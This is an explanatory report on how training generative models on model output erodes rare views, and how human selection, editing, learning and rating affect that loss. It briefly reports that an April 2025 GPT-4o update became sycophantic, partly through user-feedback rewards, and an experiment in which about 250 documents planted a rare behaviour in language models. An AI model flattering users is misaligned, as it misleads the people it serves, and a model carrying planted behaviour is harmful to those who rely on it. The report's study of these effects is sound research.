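# Which causes of lost diversity in AI training persist when people are part of the loop

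## How training on model output loses rare views, and where people enter the loop

A generative model is a computer program that learns from many examples, such as texts or images, and produces new ones of the same kind. The chatbot ChatGPT runs on one. In the early years of these models, people wrote nearly all their training text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that in August 2026, about one in four of the web pages that an automated program can collect contained text that a model had written or edited. The share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from fewer than 5 points a year over the two years before. Developers collect training text from the same web, so a new model learns partly from the output of older ones.

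Training on model output tends to make whatever was rare in the original data even rarer. Much of the theory describes a closed loop, in which each model trains only on the previous model's output and no person intervenes. On the actual web, people choose which output to post, rewrite it, absorb ideas from it, or give it a thumbs-up. The loss has several separate causes, and people probably don't affect them all in the same way.

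### Tails, and a question with four answers

A probability distribution is a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities. The running example is a hypothetical large population that splits 60, 30, 8 and 2 percent among four views on a contested moral question. A model that had learned this distribution perfectly would, if asked the question many times, give the four answers in those proportions.

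The tail of a distribution consists of its low-probability outcomes, whether these are views, phrasings or facts. In the example, the tail includes the 2 percent view and, if defined broadly, the 8 percent view. The exact cutoff doesn't affect what follows. Tail loss is a fall in the share of rare outcomes over rounds of training, whether or not that share reaches zero. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) similarly defines a failure as a drop in a model's coverage of the rare cases below a set fraction of its reference level, which a later round may repair. The next few paragraphs show why the difference between a small share and no share matters.

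Even a two percent loss can matter. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that low-probability events often concern marginalised groups and are also needed to understand complex systems. Rios-Sialer (2026) adds in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that unusual knowledge contributes to innovation and that rare events often dominate outcomes. For example, the safety of a self-driving car depends on edge cases.

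### One round of the loop

Each round fits a model to the data and then samples new data from that model. The next round fits a new model to that sample.

Suppose the first model gives the four views their exact shares, and 50 answers are sampled from it. On average, the sample will contain 30, 15, 4 and 1 of the respective views. The chance that the rarest view is missing is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent. If it is missing and the next model copies the shares in its sample, that model gives the view a probability of zero. No later round can bring the view back, because each later model learns only from its predecessor's output. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a fair die that is rolled ten times without showing a 2. If the die is then reweighted to match those rolls, a 2 becomes impossible.

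Most people know this degenerative process as model collapse, the name Shumailov and colleagues gave it. They define it as affecting successive generations of models when the output of one generation pollutes the training data of the next. In early model collapse, a model begins to lose information about the tails of the original distribution. In late model collapse, it converges on a distribution that hardly resembles the original and often has far less variety. In the four-view question, the 2 percent view, and perhaps the 8 percent view, would become rarer in the early stage while the two common answers seemed unaffected. In an extreme late stage, the model would give the same answer every time. Shumailov and colleagues studied the process in mathematical models and in several kinds of generative model, including a small language model, OPT-125M.

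The early stage is easy to miss. If a model dropped the rarest view and spread its 2 percent proportionally over the other three, its share for every view would still be within two percentage points of the population's.

This is one reason the term "model collapse" causes confusion. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, annotated 28 research papers by hand and found eight definitions. Some define collapse as a rise in a model's average error on real data, but they differ on whether any rise counts, or only a catastrophic one, or only one that grows without limit. Others concern the shape of the distribution, such as variety that shrinks towards nothing, or invented data that no real source would have produced. Another concerns how much a model gains from additional data. People who use different definitions can disagree about the same result. Schaeffer and colleagues describe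 a case in which a model's error doubled and then levelled off. One group of researchers took this for collapse because the error had risen, while another took the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped rising.

Only one of the eight definitions is relevant here, the disappearance of real tail data, and it is among those that hold up best under criticism. Schaeffer and colleagues think the popular forecasts of useless future models are unlikely to come true, partly because developers keep old data when they add new data. But they still expect models to lose some real tail data, and say it is unclear how much and how fast. The reassuring results they review concern average error, and to their knowledge nobody had connected the other definitions to assumptions about how data accumulate.

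### Three errors, and two causes missing from the list

Shumailov and colleagues attribute model collapse to three errors that compound from one generation to the next.

- *Statistical approximation error* arises because samples are finite. The lost view in the sample of 50 is an instance. The authors consider this the primary error, and it disappears as the number of samples grows towards infinity.
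- *Functional expressivity error* arises when the form of the model is too limited for the data. Their example is an attempt to fit a single bell curve to data that come from two. Picture opinions on a scale with a cluster near each end: the single curve can peak in the middle, where almost nobody stands, and more data will not help. In the absence of the other two errors, this one does its damage only in the first generation, since afterwards the data already have a shape that the model can represent.
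- *Functional approximation error* comes from the learning procedure, for example from a structural bias in the training algorithm or from the choice of the objective that training pursues. It would remain even with infinite data and a perfectly flexible model.

From here on, this report mostly uses two shorter terms, drift and learner bias. Drift is random change in shares that comes from finite samples and has no preferred direction. Learner bias is a learner's systematic tendency to favour some patterns whatever the data, and it covers much of what the expressivity and approximation errors describe. "Learner" includes people, since they have such tendencies too.

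Shumailov and colleagues note that the list is incomplete and mention the limited numerical precision of computers as another source of error. Precision matters little here, but the list also doesn't separately include two causes that matter a lot.

One is truncated sampling. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and whoever runs the model chooses how to draw from those probabilities. Common methods discard the least probable options before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable, while nucleus (top-p) sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. If the four views were four such options and the total were 95 percent, nucleus sampling would keep the three most common, which add up to 98 percent, and discard the rarest every time, whether the sample held 50 answers or 50 billion. Dohmatob, Feng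 and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, therefore separate these deliberate choices from the effect of finite samples. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, still work with the three errors but also note that narrow sampling settings remove rare events from the text that becomes the next training set.

The other is preference optimisation, which means training a model, or selecting its outputs, to raise a score, called the reward, that measures what people prefer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works in ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them with several reward signals, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. If the reward favours the 60 percent view even slightly, the update pushes the model towards that view. Rios-Sialer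 cites studies in which models given this or related kinds of training show less conceptual diversity than their base models.

Cutting off improbable options and training for approval differ in an important way from functional approximation error, although Shumailov and colleagues count the choice of objective as a source of that error. An approximation error is a failure to reproduce the data. People who use either of these methods depart from the data on purpose, and a more capable learner does not remove the departure. If the reward disfavours a rare view, a learner that optimises the reward more effectively will lose more of that view.

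### Four places where people come in

The human step is the point in the loop where people select, edit, learn from or rate model output before it returns to training. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) contrasts the closed technical loop of the model-collapse literature with an open social loop, in which every contribution from a machine passes through human or institutional selection before it persists. The social loop can run without retraining, and it helps determine what future training collections will contain. The article is conceptual, with empirical studies as illustration, and deals more with language in general than with rare views.

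Selecting is the simplest of the four steps. A user of Midjourney, an image generator, types a description, receives four images, and asks for a larger version of the one he likes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes how these choices enter training data. The dataset JourneyDB includes only images that users picked for enlargement, so models trained on it get no examples of the rejected ones.

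Editing, or co-writing, changes the output itself. For example, a press officer might have a model draft an announcement, then delete a paragraph and add a quotation from her director before publishing it. This is already common. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite estimates that by late 2024 models had assisted with roughly 14 percent of the text in United Nations press releases and up to 24 percent in corporate ones. These estimates don't measure how much people changed the drafts, which is what matters most for preserving rare views.

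The third kind of human step is learning, which can pass on a model's influence even when no machine-written sentence survives. Suppose a student asks a chatbot to explain the arguments about the four-view question, and a month later writes an essay on it without help. Only the essay reaches the web, but the student's idea of which views exist may have come from the chatbot. Liapis and Panagopoulos call it appropriation when a formulation first met in machine output reappears in a person's unassisted language. They cite a preprint reporting that words typical of language models have become more frequent in unscripted speech since the release of ChatGPT. This is evidence about vocabulary, and separate evidence is needed to show whether opinions spread the same way.

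A user who gives an answer a thumbs-up contributes a judgement rather than text. OpenAI used such ratings as an additional reward signal in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic (too eager to please). The company attributed the shift to several changes combined, and said that user feedback, which can favour agreeable responses, had probably amplified it.

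People can do more to preserve a rare view at some steps than at others. When they select or rate, they can work only with what the model has produced. Liapis and Panagopoulos point out that if models do not propose a formulation, nobody can select it from their output, whatever standards people apply. A low probability is nearly as much of an obstacle as zero. If each of four candidate answers has a 2 percent chance of expressing the rarest view, a user will find that view among the four only about 8 times in 100, so even someone who would always choose it rarely gets the chance. An editor can type in a view that the model left out, and so can a student who remembers it from a book or from home, but they may not do so. Deference, which means adopting the model's answer in place of one's own judgement, can also remove rare views, and it has no counterpart in a loop without people.

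### When a mechanism survives

Any mechanism persists if its conditions still hold after the human step and people do not restore rare outcomes as fast as they are lost.

The first half concerns what a mechanism needs to operate. Truncated sampling can reduce diversity only if the training data comes from a sampler that cuts off improbable options. That condition still holds for the man with the birthday card, because all four of his images were generated with the same settings. The student with the essay breaks the direct link because she writes the sentences herself, though an indirect link may remain if the chatbot's explanation was her only source.

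The second half is a comparison of rates, so the presence of people alone proves little. As an invented example, suppose the rarest view starts with a 2 percent share, and a mechanism removes a quarter of its share in every round. Suppose also that a tenth of each new training set is fresh human data, meaning answers or text that people produce from sources other than the model in the loop, and that the view keeps its 2 percent share in that data. After one round, the view's share of the training set is a tenth of 2 percent plus nine tenths of 1.5 percent, or 1.55 percent, so people have restored less than the mechanism removed.

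The share then falls more slowly, because each round removes less as the share shrinks, while the fresh data add the same amount each time. It settles at about 0.6 percent, where losses and additions balance. The fresh data keep the view from disappearing, which no later model in a closed loop could have reversed. But the view still suffers tail loss, since its share is less than a third of what it is among people.

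## Loss by chance when samples are finite

Drift can remove a view whenever the sample is finite. As in the earlier calculation for 50 answers, a view with share q is missing from M independent answers with probability (1 − q)^M. For the 2 percent view, that chance is 67 percent with 20 answers and 13 percent with 100, and it takes 228 answers to push it below 1 percent. The 8 percent view is missing from only 19 percent of samples of 20 answers, and from about one in 4,000 samples of 100.

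As a rule of thumb, a sample of 1/q answers contains the view once on average and misses it a little over a third of the time. For a view that one person in 10,000 holds, even those odds require 10,000 answers. M counts only the answers to this one question. A training set of trillions of words may hold just a few dozen passages on an obscure moral question, in which case M is a few dozen.

### Why a closed loop ends with one view

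A view that appears in the first sample can still be lost later. With 100 answers, the 2 percent view appears twice on average, but the next model copies whatever share the sample actually contains. That share is zero in 13 percent of cases, 1 percent in 27 percent, 2 percent in another 27 percent, and higher in the rest. If it falls to 1 percent, the chance of losing the view in the following round rises to 37 percent. The share doesn't tend to return to 2 percent because, as Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) note in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, future models depend only on the latest sample. The view is gone from 28 percent of such loops by the end of the second round, and from roughly 70 percent by the tenth.

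*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats this process as a random walk in which the sample size determines the length of each step. Infinite samples would keep each view's share constant, but with finite samples the shares keep changing. As long as at least two views remain, every round carries some chance that one will disappear. A lost view can't return, so after enough rounds only one will remain.

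When only drift is at work, a view's chance of being the last one left equals its starting share. Drift has no preferred direction, so a view's expected share in the next round equals its share now. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. Imagine 1,000 separate loops that all start from the four-view question. The average share of the 2 percent view across the loops stays at about 2 percent in every round. Each loop eventually ends with a single view, so the average can stay there only if about 20 loops end with the rarest view. By the same reasoning, about 600 end with the most common view, 300 with the second and 80 with the third. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) derives this result formally. If the loops also systematically favoured common answers, they would almost never end with the 2 percent view.

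A simple formula also gives the speed of the narrowing. Population geneticists measure diversity as the chance that two random draws differ. In the four-view question, two random people agree with probability 0.60² + 0.30² + 0.08² + 0.02², or about 46 percent, so diversity starts at 54 percent. If each new model copies the shares in a sample of M answers from the previous model, drawing two answers from the new model is like picking twice at random from that sample. With probability 1/M, both picks are the same sampled answer, so they agree. Otherwise they are two separate answers from the previous model, which differ as often as any two random answers from that model. Expected diversity is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/M in each round. It halves in about 69 rounds if M is 100, and in about 14 rounds if M is 20.

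However, this measure changes little when a rare view is lost. Dropping the 2 percent view and rescaling the others would lower diversity only from 54.3 to 52.5 percent. With 100 answers a round, more than a quarter of the loops have lost the rarest view after two rounds, but expected diversity is only 2 percent lower.

This process is the Wright-Fisher model of population genetics, in which every copy of a gene in a new generation is a random draw from the copies in the old one. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, shows that retraining exactly reproduces this model if the learner copies the proportions in its sample unchanged. He compares the loss to the way rare surnames die out in small villages even though nobody selects against them. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, had already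 interpreted the narrowing of language models' output this way, with words in place of gene variants.

Human learners can drift too. Reali and Griffiths (2010), in *Words as alleles*, studied chains of idealised people who learn how often others use each variant of a linguistic form and pass those frequencies on through their own speech. They proved that such chains are equivalent to the Wright-Fisher model. Their model could account for the S-shaped curve that language changes tend to follow, and for the relationship between a word's frequency and its rate of extinction, without assuming that learners prefer any variant. Crutchfield and Whalen (2012), in *Structural Drift*, likewise compare a chain of learners to the game of Telephone, in which a message changes as it passes from player to player. So replacing a model with a person at one link of the chain doesn't in itself stop drift. The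 amount of drift depends on how many separate draws get through that link and whether the person adds any from elsewhere.

Real networks don't exactly reproduce the proportions of each kind of item in their training data. Gilestro trained an image generator on its own output, and it went from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen rounds, faster than expected from drift alone. Two generators of short sequences lost variety more slowly than expected because they gave some probability to items they had never seen. These departures are learner bias, which has a consistent direction and so does not average out across loops.

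### Keeping the old data

Everything so far assumes that each round's output replaces the previous round's data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if the data accumulate instead, so that each model trains on the original human data plus the output of all earlier models.

The error can be calculated exactly for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each round's data replace the previous round's, the model's error after n rounds is n times its error after the first. If the data accumulate, the first-round error is multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is 10 times the first-round error with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation. The terms are squared because the newest batch in round i is only 1/i of the accumulated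 data, so its random noise moves the fitted line only 1/i as far, and the error depends on the square of that distance.

The same sum applies to the four-view question. If a pool starts with 100 real answers, every round adds 100 generated ones, and each new model copies the share of each view in the whole pool, then the first sample removes 1 percent of expected diversity, the second a quarter as much, the third a ninth as much, and so on. The total loss never exceeds about 1.6 percent, however long the loop runs. If each round's answers replace the pool instead, the loop loses 1 percent in every round.

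That is a big improvement, but the rarest view still doesn't stay at 2 percent. Its share remains close to whatever the early rounds produced by chance, because later batches are too small a part of the pool to change it much. The standard deviation of the final share is about 1.8 percentage points, almost as large as the share. In 13 percent of cases, the original 100 answers don't include the view, so it never enters the pool.

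Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. The models got worse over the rounds when generated stories replaced the old ones, and stayed as good or improved when the stories accumulated. Accumulation also makes the training set larger. Size didn't explain the difference, since models trained on equally large sets of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly.

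Their test with images reveals more about rare outcomes. They trained a series of image generators on photographs of faces. Under replacement, the generated faces ended up looking essentially alike. Under accumulation, they still varied in major respects such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. By the researchers' definition, a loop avoids collapse if its error stays bounded, so a model can meet that standard while losing less common features. The experiment can't show how much of this loss came from chance rather than the limits of that type of generator. No person selected or edited the output, and the researchers list human filtering among the questions for later work.

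### One outside answer in every round

A loop can also get new data from outside. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* reports that Roudi and his colleagues claim a single human-made data point can prevent model collapse, even if all the other data are AI-generated. *Physical Review Letters* published the claim in May 2026.

The claim is correct in its setting, where the outside point arrives in every round alongside the M points that the model generates. A single human answer at the start would not be enough. The theorem covers exponential families, a class of relatively simple statistical models that includes the bell curve, the biased coin and a plain list of shares like the one in the four-view question. The derivation assumes that M is large, and the outcome depends on the model and the outside source. Jangjoo and colleagues caution that large neural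 networks, which have far more adjustable parameters than classical statistics assumes, operate in a very different regime. Roudi told Live Science that the next step is to test larger and more complex models.

One outside answer can matter even among a million because a larger M dilutes the outside answer but slows drift in the same proportion. The two effects cancel, so the long-run balance depends on the number of outside answers per round and not on the number of generated ones. Jangjoo and colleagues give a formula for this balance. If m outside answers arrive in each round, the long-run probability of finding the model in a given state is proportional to e^(−2mD), where D measures how badly the model in that state fits the outside source. If m is zero, the formula yields no valid distribution, and the loop collapses.

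Gilestro reaches the same conclusion using genetics, comparing fresh human data to migrants who bring lost gene variants back to an isolated population. He finds that m outside answers per round preserve about 2m/(2m + 1) of the source's diversity, provided that generated answers far outnumber them. One outside answer per round preserves two thirds, and ten preserve 95 percent. Conservation biologists have a similar rule of thumb of one migrant per generation.

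But overall diversity is a poor guide to what happens to the rarest view, both here and in the closed loop. The table below applies both results to the four-view question, with outside answers from random members of the population. The last two columns cover the 2 percent view.

| Outside answers per round | Diversity preserved | Chance that at least one of them expresses the 2 percent view | Rounds in which the model gives that view less than 1 percent |
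|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 2% | 86% |
| 10 | 95% | 18% | 55% |
| 50 | 99% | 64% | 26% |
| 500 | 99.9% | almost 100% | 0.3% |

With one outside answer per round, the loop never settles permanently on a single view. The rarest view's share averages 2 percent over a very long run, but it stays near zero for long stretches and occasionally rises far above the view's share among people. In a typical round, the view is rarer in the model than among people. Ten outside answers per round preserve 95 percent of the diversity, but in more than half of rounds the rarest view still has less than half the share it has among people.

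Gilestro concludes that the rarest item one refuses to lose should determine how much real data to use in each round. If that item makes up one in 10,000 real examples, each round needs about 10,000 real examples. Even then, the item has only a 63 percent chance of appearing in a given round, and it may be lost again in the next sample.

A larger training set slows drift, so the absolute number of fresh answers matters here. But in the example where a mechanism removes a quarter of a view's share in every round, a larger training set doesn't slow the loss, so the proportion of fresh data determines the share at which the view settles.

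The fresh answers also need to be about the right subject. Gilestro ran a simulation with 1,000 items divided among ten topics, using a fixed amount of real data either on one topic or evenly across all ten. Concentrating the data preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading it evenly preserved 7 percent. So a million new human posts about football would not help with the four-view question.

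Gilestro cites an experiment as evidence that these rules may extend to real training. About 250 documents were enough to plant a rare behaviour in language models of very different sizes, even though the largest trained on twenty times more data than the smallest. This is consistent with a rule that depends on the number of examples rather than their share of the data. However, someone planting a behaviour can make all 250 documents reinforce it in the same way, while people who hold a rare moral view argue for it in many different ways. In Gilestro's own trained networks, real data reduced collapse every time, but more gradually than his formula predicts. The formula can be verified by hand, but his own experiments call for more caution because they come from a single-author preprint for which AI models wrote the code and ran the tests under his direction.

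### A thousand people and twenty answers

People can weaken drift by increasing the number of separate draws and by contributing answers that don't come from the model. Drift hardly matters for a question that many people answer independently. If 1,000 people answer the four-view question from their own convictions, the chance that nobody expresses the 2 percent view is about one in 600 million.

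The number of people can overstate the number of independent answers, though. Suppose that 20 chatbot answers to the question circulate widely, and that 1,000 people each repost one of them. A developer who collects the posts has 1,000 documents, but there is a 67 percent chance that the rarest view is missing from the 20 answers, and therefore from all the documents. Two random posts repeat the same original answer about one time in 20, so the loop loses about 5 percent of its diversity in that round, compared with 0.1 percent if the 1,000 answers were independent. Population geneticists would say that the effective population size is about 20, because an ideal population of that size would lose diversity at the same rate.

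A minority of people who write independently makes this loss much less likely. If 100 of the 1,000 ignore the chatbot and write what they think, the collection comes from 120 separate draws, and the chance that the rarest view is missing falls from 67 to 9 percent. Most of the protection depends on those 100 continuing to write what they think, and they may stop if they come to defer to the model.

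Drift also depends on how people get their answers. If each of the 1,000 people asks the chatbot separately, and it draws from its full range of answers each time, the posts contain 1,000 independent draws and drift is slow again. Similarly, a student who reads three chatbot answers has a 94 percent chance of never meeting the rarest view. But if 1,000 students each read a separate set of three answers and write an essay about one of them, picked at random, the essays as a group will almost certainly include that view, provided the model still produces it.

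In experiments, people who used the same model produced overlapping work. In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025), Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalysed a series of experiments by Lee and Chung, who had randomly assigned people to do creative tasks with or without ChatGPT. Across five experiments, help from ChatGPT consistently led to a narrower set of ideas. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94 percent of the ideas from ChatGPT users shared overlapping concepts, even though ChatGPT could make individual ideas more creative. HR Dive reports that nine participants independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle", while the ideas of people who worked without ChatGPT were all unique.

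A person in this study could easily have thought that ChatGPT had made her more original. Her idea may well have been better, and she couldn't have known that eight other people had chosen the same name. Only someone who compared the whole group's ideas could see the loss of variety. Since each participant submitted one idea, the study measures variety between people and can't show whether one person's ideas would stay varied over several attempts.

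The study also leaves open how much of the overlap is due to chance. Participants weren't passing around 20 fixed answers, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* notes that they converged even when they worked independently. This suggests they were drawing separately from a model that strongly favours a few ideas, such as the breeze castle, in which case more participants would mostly have repeated those ideas. Larger samples reduce drift but don't widen the range of what a model is likely to produce. The study is therefore good evidence that a count of people overstates the variety of what they write with a model's help, but much weaker evidence of drift. It also dealt with toys and gifts, and people may hold more firmly to their own moral views.

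### Many models, or one model many times

People could avoid this bottleneck by using different models. If several loops run separately, drift will remove different views from each, and someone who consults them all can recover most of what any one has lost. Suppose each of five models has a 64 percent chance of still giving the rarest view, as after a single round with 50 answers. If their losses are independent, there is a 99.4 percent chance that at least one still gives it.

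However, models that share training data or methods may lose the same views. Gilestro's formula for this case includes the correlation between the models. With a correlation of 0.8, the chance that at least one of the five has the view drops to 71 percent, not much better than with a single model. PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* describes an experiment in which researchers told chatbots to give bold, unconventional answers. Individual answers became slightly more original, but the models' answers remained similar to one another. That result concerns creative tasks and doesn't give a correlation for moral views, but it suggests that five chatbots offer fewer than five independent chances.

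### Rare questions and small pools

When people are part of the loop, drift is mainly a danger on questions that few independent people address. Similarly, in language, Ventura, Plotkin and Roberts (2022) explain that chance has more influence on rarely used words, because learners hear fewer examples of them and small samples vary more. Even a language with millions of speakers can lose an unusual form of a rare word by chance.

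Ratings can have the same problem. A company might employ thousands of raters but have only five of them judge the answers to the four-view question. There is then a 90 percent chance that none of the five holds the 2 percent view, and a 66 percent chance that none holds the 8 percent view, no matter how many raters work on other questions. If the company draws five new raters for every round, the gaps will tend to even out over time, as long as the model still produces the rare answers. If it keeps the same five, further rounds won't correct for views missing from the first draw.

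Two questions with the same 60, 30, 8 and 2 percent split can therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to lose a view by chance. Thousands of people may write about capital punishment between one round of training and the next, so drift on that question will be negligible even if chatbots write just as much. For a question about an uncommon medical procedure, in a language with few speakers, perhaps a dozen people will write without a model's help. The chance that none of the twelve expresses the rarest view is 78 percent.

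## Loss through the habits of the learner, machine or human

Collecting many independent answers makes a rare view less likely to be lost by chance, but it doesn't correct a learner that makes the same mistake every time. If a view appears in 2 percent of answers, and a model gives it a share of 1.5 percent after training on a thousand answers and still 1.5 percent after training on a billion, the missing half point comes from the learner.

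People have these habits too. Psychologists and linguists were studying them long before anyone trained a language model on its own output, often by passing words or patterns along a chain of people and examining what the last person produced.

### Two clusters and one curve

Of the three errors that Shumailov and colleagues list, functional expressivity error is the easiest to calculate. Suppose that people's opinions are scored from 0 to 100. About 98 percent of people cluster around 30 and the other 2 percent around 80, and each cluster is a bell curve, or Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 5. The best fit for a learner that can draw only one bell curve is centred on 31, with a standard deviation of 8.6. Almost 2 percent of the population scores above 70, but only about 3 in a million do in the fitted curve. The rare cluster disappears in a single round, and not by chance, because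 these figures assume unlimited data.

In a closed loop, pure expressivity error reduces diversity only once, because the next learner's data already form a single bell curve. But if people add fresh answers, the second cluster returns to the training data in every round, and the learner flattens it into a single bell curve again. Only a more flexible model could reproduce the rare view that people keep supplying.

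Today's language models can easily represent two clusters, so functional approximation error is probably the bigger problem. Suppose the learner can fit two curves, but its training procedure gives the rare cluster only nine tenths of its share of the data. The next learner trains on that output and again keeps nine tenths. After ten rounds, the cluster's share has fallen from 2 percent to 0.7 percent. Unlike the learner limited to a single curve, this one cannot reproduce its data exactly until the rare cluster is gone.

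*Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025), a position paper, gives a real example from machine translation experiments. The systems translated the English word "president" into French as the masculine *président* far more often than the feminine *présidente*, which reflected an imbalance in their data. Under repeated training, the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared. French speakers need that form to refer to a group of female presidents, even if they rarely do so. The learner's habits may not be the only cause, since translation systems also tend to choose high-probability wording when they generate text.

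Learner bias doesn't always narrow the output. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models and people on the chance that two answers agree. They show mathematically that random variation between training runs always raises average agreement, while a systematic error can raise or lower it. Before further training, three of the four small chat models had a typical agreement rate 1.6 to 2.9 times that of people on questions from three large opinion surveys. On programming problems, the models ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 times the human rate. Further training on enough human answers brought the ratio close to 1 on the surveys and moved it towards 1, from above and below, on the programming problems.

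That is encouraging because it suggests that much of the bias comes from unfinished learning, which real data can correct. But the correction depended on human answers, and in a loop the next model's training data come from the previous model. The same procedure would then teach the next model to match the previous model's errors. Like other measures of overall diversity, this one would barely change if the 2 percent view disappeared.

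### Where a chain of learners ends up

Anyone who learns from limited evidence has to fill the gaps with expectations. Meylan, Nair and Griffiths (2021), in *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction*, give the example of someone who hears "I bought a bear at the farmers' market". The sound fits "bear" perfectly and "pear" slightly less well, say 1 against 0.8. But before hearing the word, the listener would have put the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of "pear". Multiplying each expectation by its fit gives 0.1 for "bear" and 0.72 for "pear", so the listener concludes with 88 percent confidence that the speaker bought a pear. This is usually sensible, but it leads the listener to mishear a speaker who did buy a bear.

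The calculation uses Bayes' rule. The listener's expectation before hearing the word is the prior, and the updated probability is the posterior. The rule is P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d), where h is a hypothesis, such as "pear", and d is the data, such as the sound.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved that under certain conditions only the prior remains at the end of a chain in which each person learns from the previous one. Learning from others who learned the same way is called iterated learning. In their model, each learner picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior probability, then produces data for the next learner.

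The four-view question can be turned into such a chain of readers. Each reads one anonymous essay, judges which of the four views it supports, adopts that view, and writes an essay for the next reader. Essays are imperfect evidence, so a reader sometimes gets the author's view wrong.

The first step of the proof shows that once the distribution of views matches the prior, it stays the same. If a reader holds each view h with its prior probability, P(h), the chance that he holds view h and writes essay d is P(h) × P(d | h). Summing this over the four views gives P(d), the overall chance that he writes essay d. The next reader therefore meets essay d with probability P(d), and then adopts view h with probability P(h | d). By Bayes' rule, the product of these probabilities is P(h) × P(d | h). Summing this product over every possible essay gives P(h), because the probabilities of all the essays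 that someone with view h might write sum to 1. So the next reader also holds each view with its prior probability.

The second step uses a standard result about Markov chains, which are processes whose next state depends only on the current one. If the chain can eventually get from any view to any other and doesn't move through them in a fixed cycle, it has only one stable distribution and approaches it from every starting point. The first essay's influence fades because it is only one piece of evidence, while the prior affects every reader.

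Giving each reader more evidence slows the convergence but doesn't change the end result. If the readers' prior for the rarest view is 2 percent, the current reader will hold that view in about 2 percent of long chains, even if every chain began with an essay for the majority view. If the prior is 10 percent, the view becomes more common than it was, and if the prior is zero, no reader will ever adopt it.

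Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of a learner's prior as the amount of evidence the learner would need before adopting a hypothesis. It reflects existing opinions and anything else that makes an idea easier or harder to pick up, such as memory limits or knowledge from elsewhere. A moral view that takes three pages to explain may have a low prior even among people who would find it convincing if they understood it.

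The proof assumes that every learner has the same prior, knows how the data came about, and follows Bayes' rule. Nobody has established when neural network training comes close enough to Bayes' rule. For models, the theorem is therefore better evidence about the direction of change than about the exact endpoint.

### When the likeliest answer always wins

The result changes if learners always choose the most probable hypothesis instead of picking in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose there are two ways to say something, A and B, and learners start with a slight preference for A, 60 to 40. Each learner hears one utterance. A fifth of utterances fit both forms equally well. Of the rest, 95 percent point to the form the speaker uses and 5 percent point to the other.

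Learners who choose each form in proportion to its probability end up using A 60 percent of the time, as the theorem predicts. Learners who always choose the most probable form use A when the evidence is ambiguous and otherwise follow the evidence, which is then strong enough to outweigh their preference for A. Those who learn from a B speaker therefore adopt A 24 percent of the time, and those who learn from an A speaker adopt B 4 percent of the time. In the long run, A's share is 24/(24 + 4), or 86 percent.

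A prior of 51 to 49 would lead to the same 86 percent, because the prior only determines which form the learner chooses when the evidence is ambiguous. If half of all utterances were ambiguous, A's share would be 95 percent. *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths, 2007) showed that cultural transmission can turn weak biases into strong universal features of language in this way. So you can't infer from a near-universal habit that each person strongly prefers it.

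A learner that always chooses the most probable view is a serious problem for rare ones. When the evidence is ambiguous, it never chooses a view with a 2 percent prior, so that view depends entirely on clear statements by people who already hold it. Griffiths and Kalish note that human learners often choose roughly in proportion to probabilities, which would make them less destructive. Experiments with chains of people provide more direct evidence.

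### How people change what they pass on

Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested the theory on 288 psychology students. A student saw a horizontal bar on a screen and guessed the height of a vertical bar that went with it. She practised on 50 examples, with feedback after each guess, then made 50 more guesses without feedback. Her unaided guesses became the "correct" answers for the next student, who didn't know they came from a person.

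The experiment divided 32 chains of nine students equally among four starting rules. The first rule matched longer horizontal bars with taller vertical ones, the second reversed that relationship, the third followed a U-shaped curve, and the fourth paired the bars at random. Within a few generations, the students' answers converged on the first rule in 28 of the 32 chains, including most of those that had started with another rule. Three chains settled on the reversed rule, and one hadn't settled by the end.

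The students in this experiment lost the U-shape without meaning to simplify anything. They were trying to reproduce what they had seen, and the early ones had just practised on correct examples. The same can happen in any loop where people learn from a chatbot and then write in their own words. Even if the model reproduces an unusual pattern, its readers can fail to pass it on. But a less favoured pattern can sometimes persist, as in the three chains that settled on the reversed rule.

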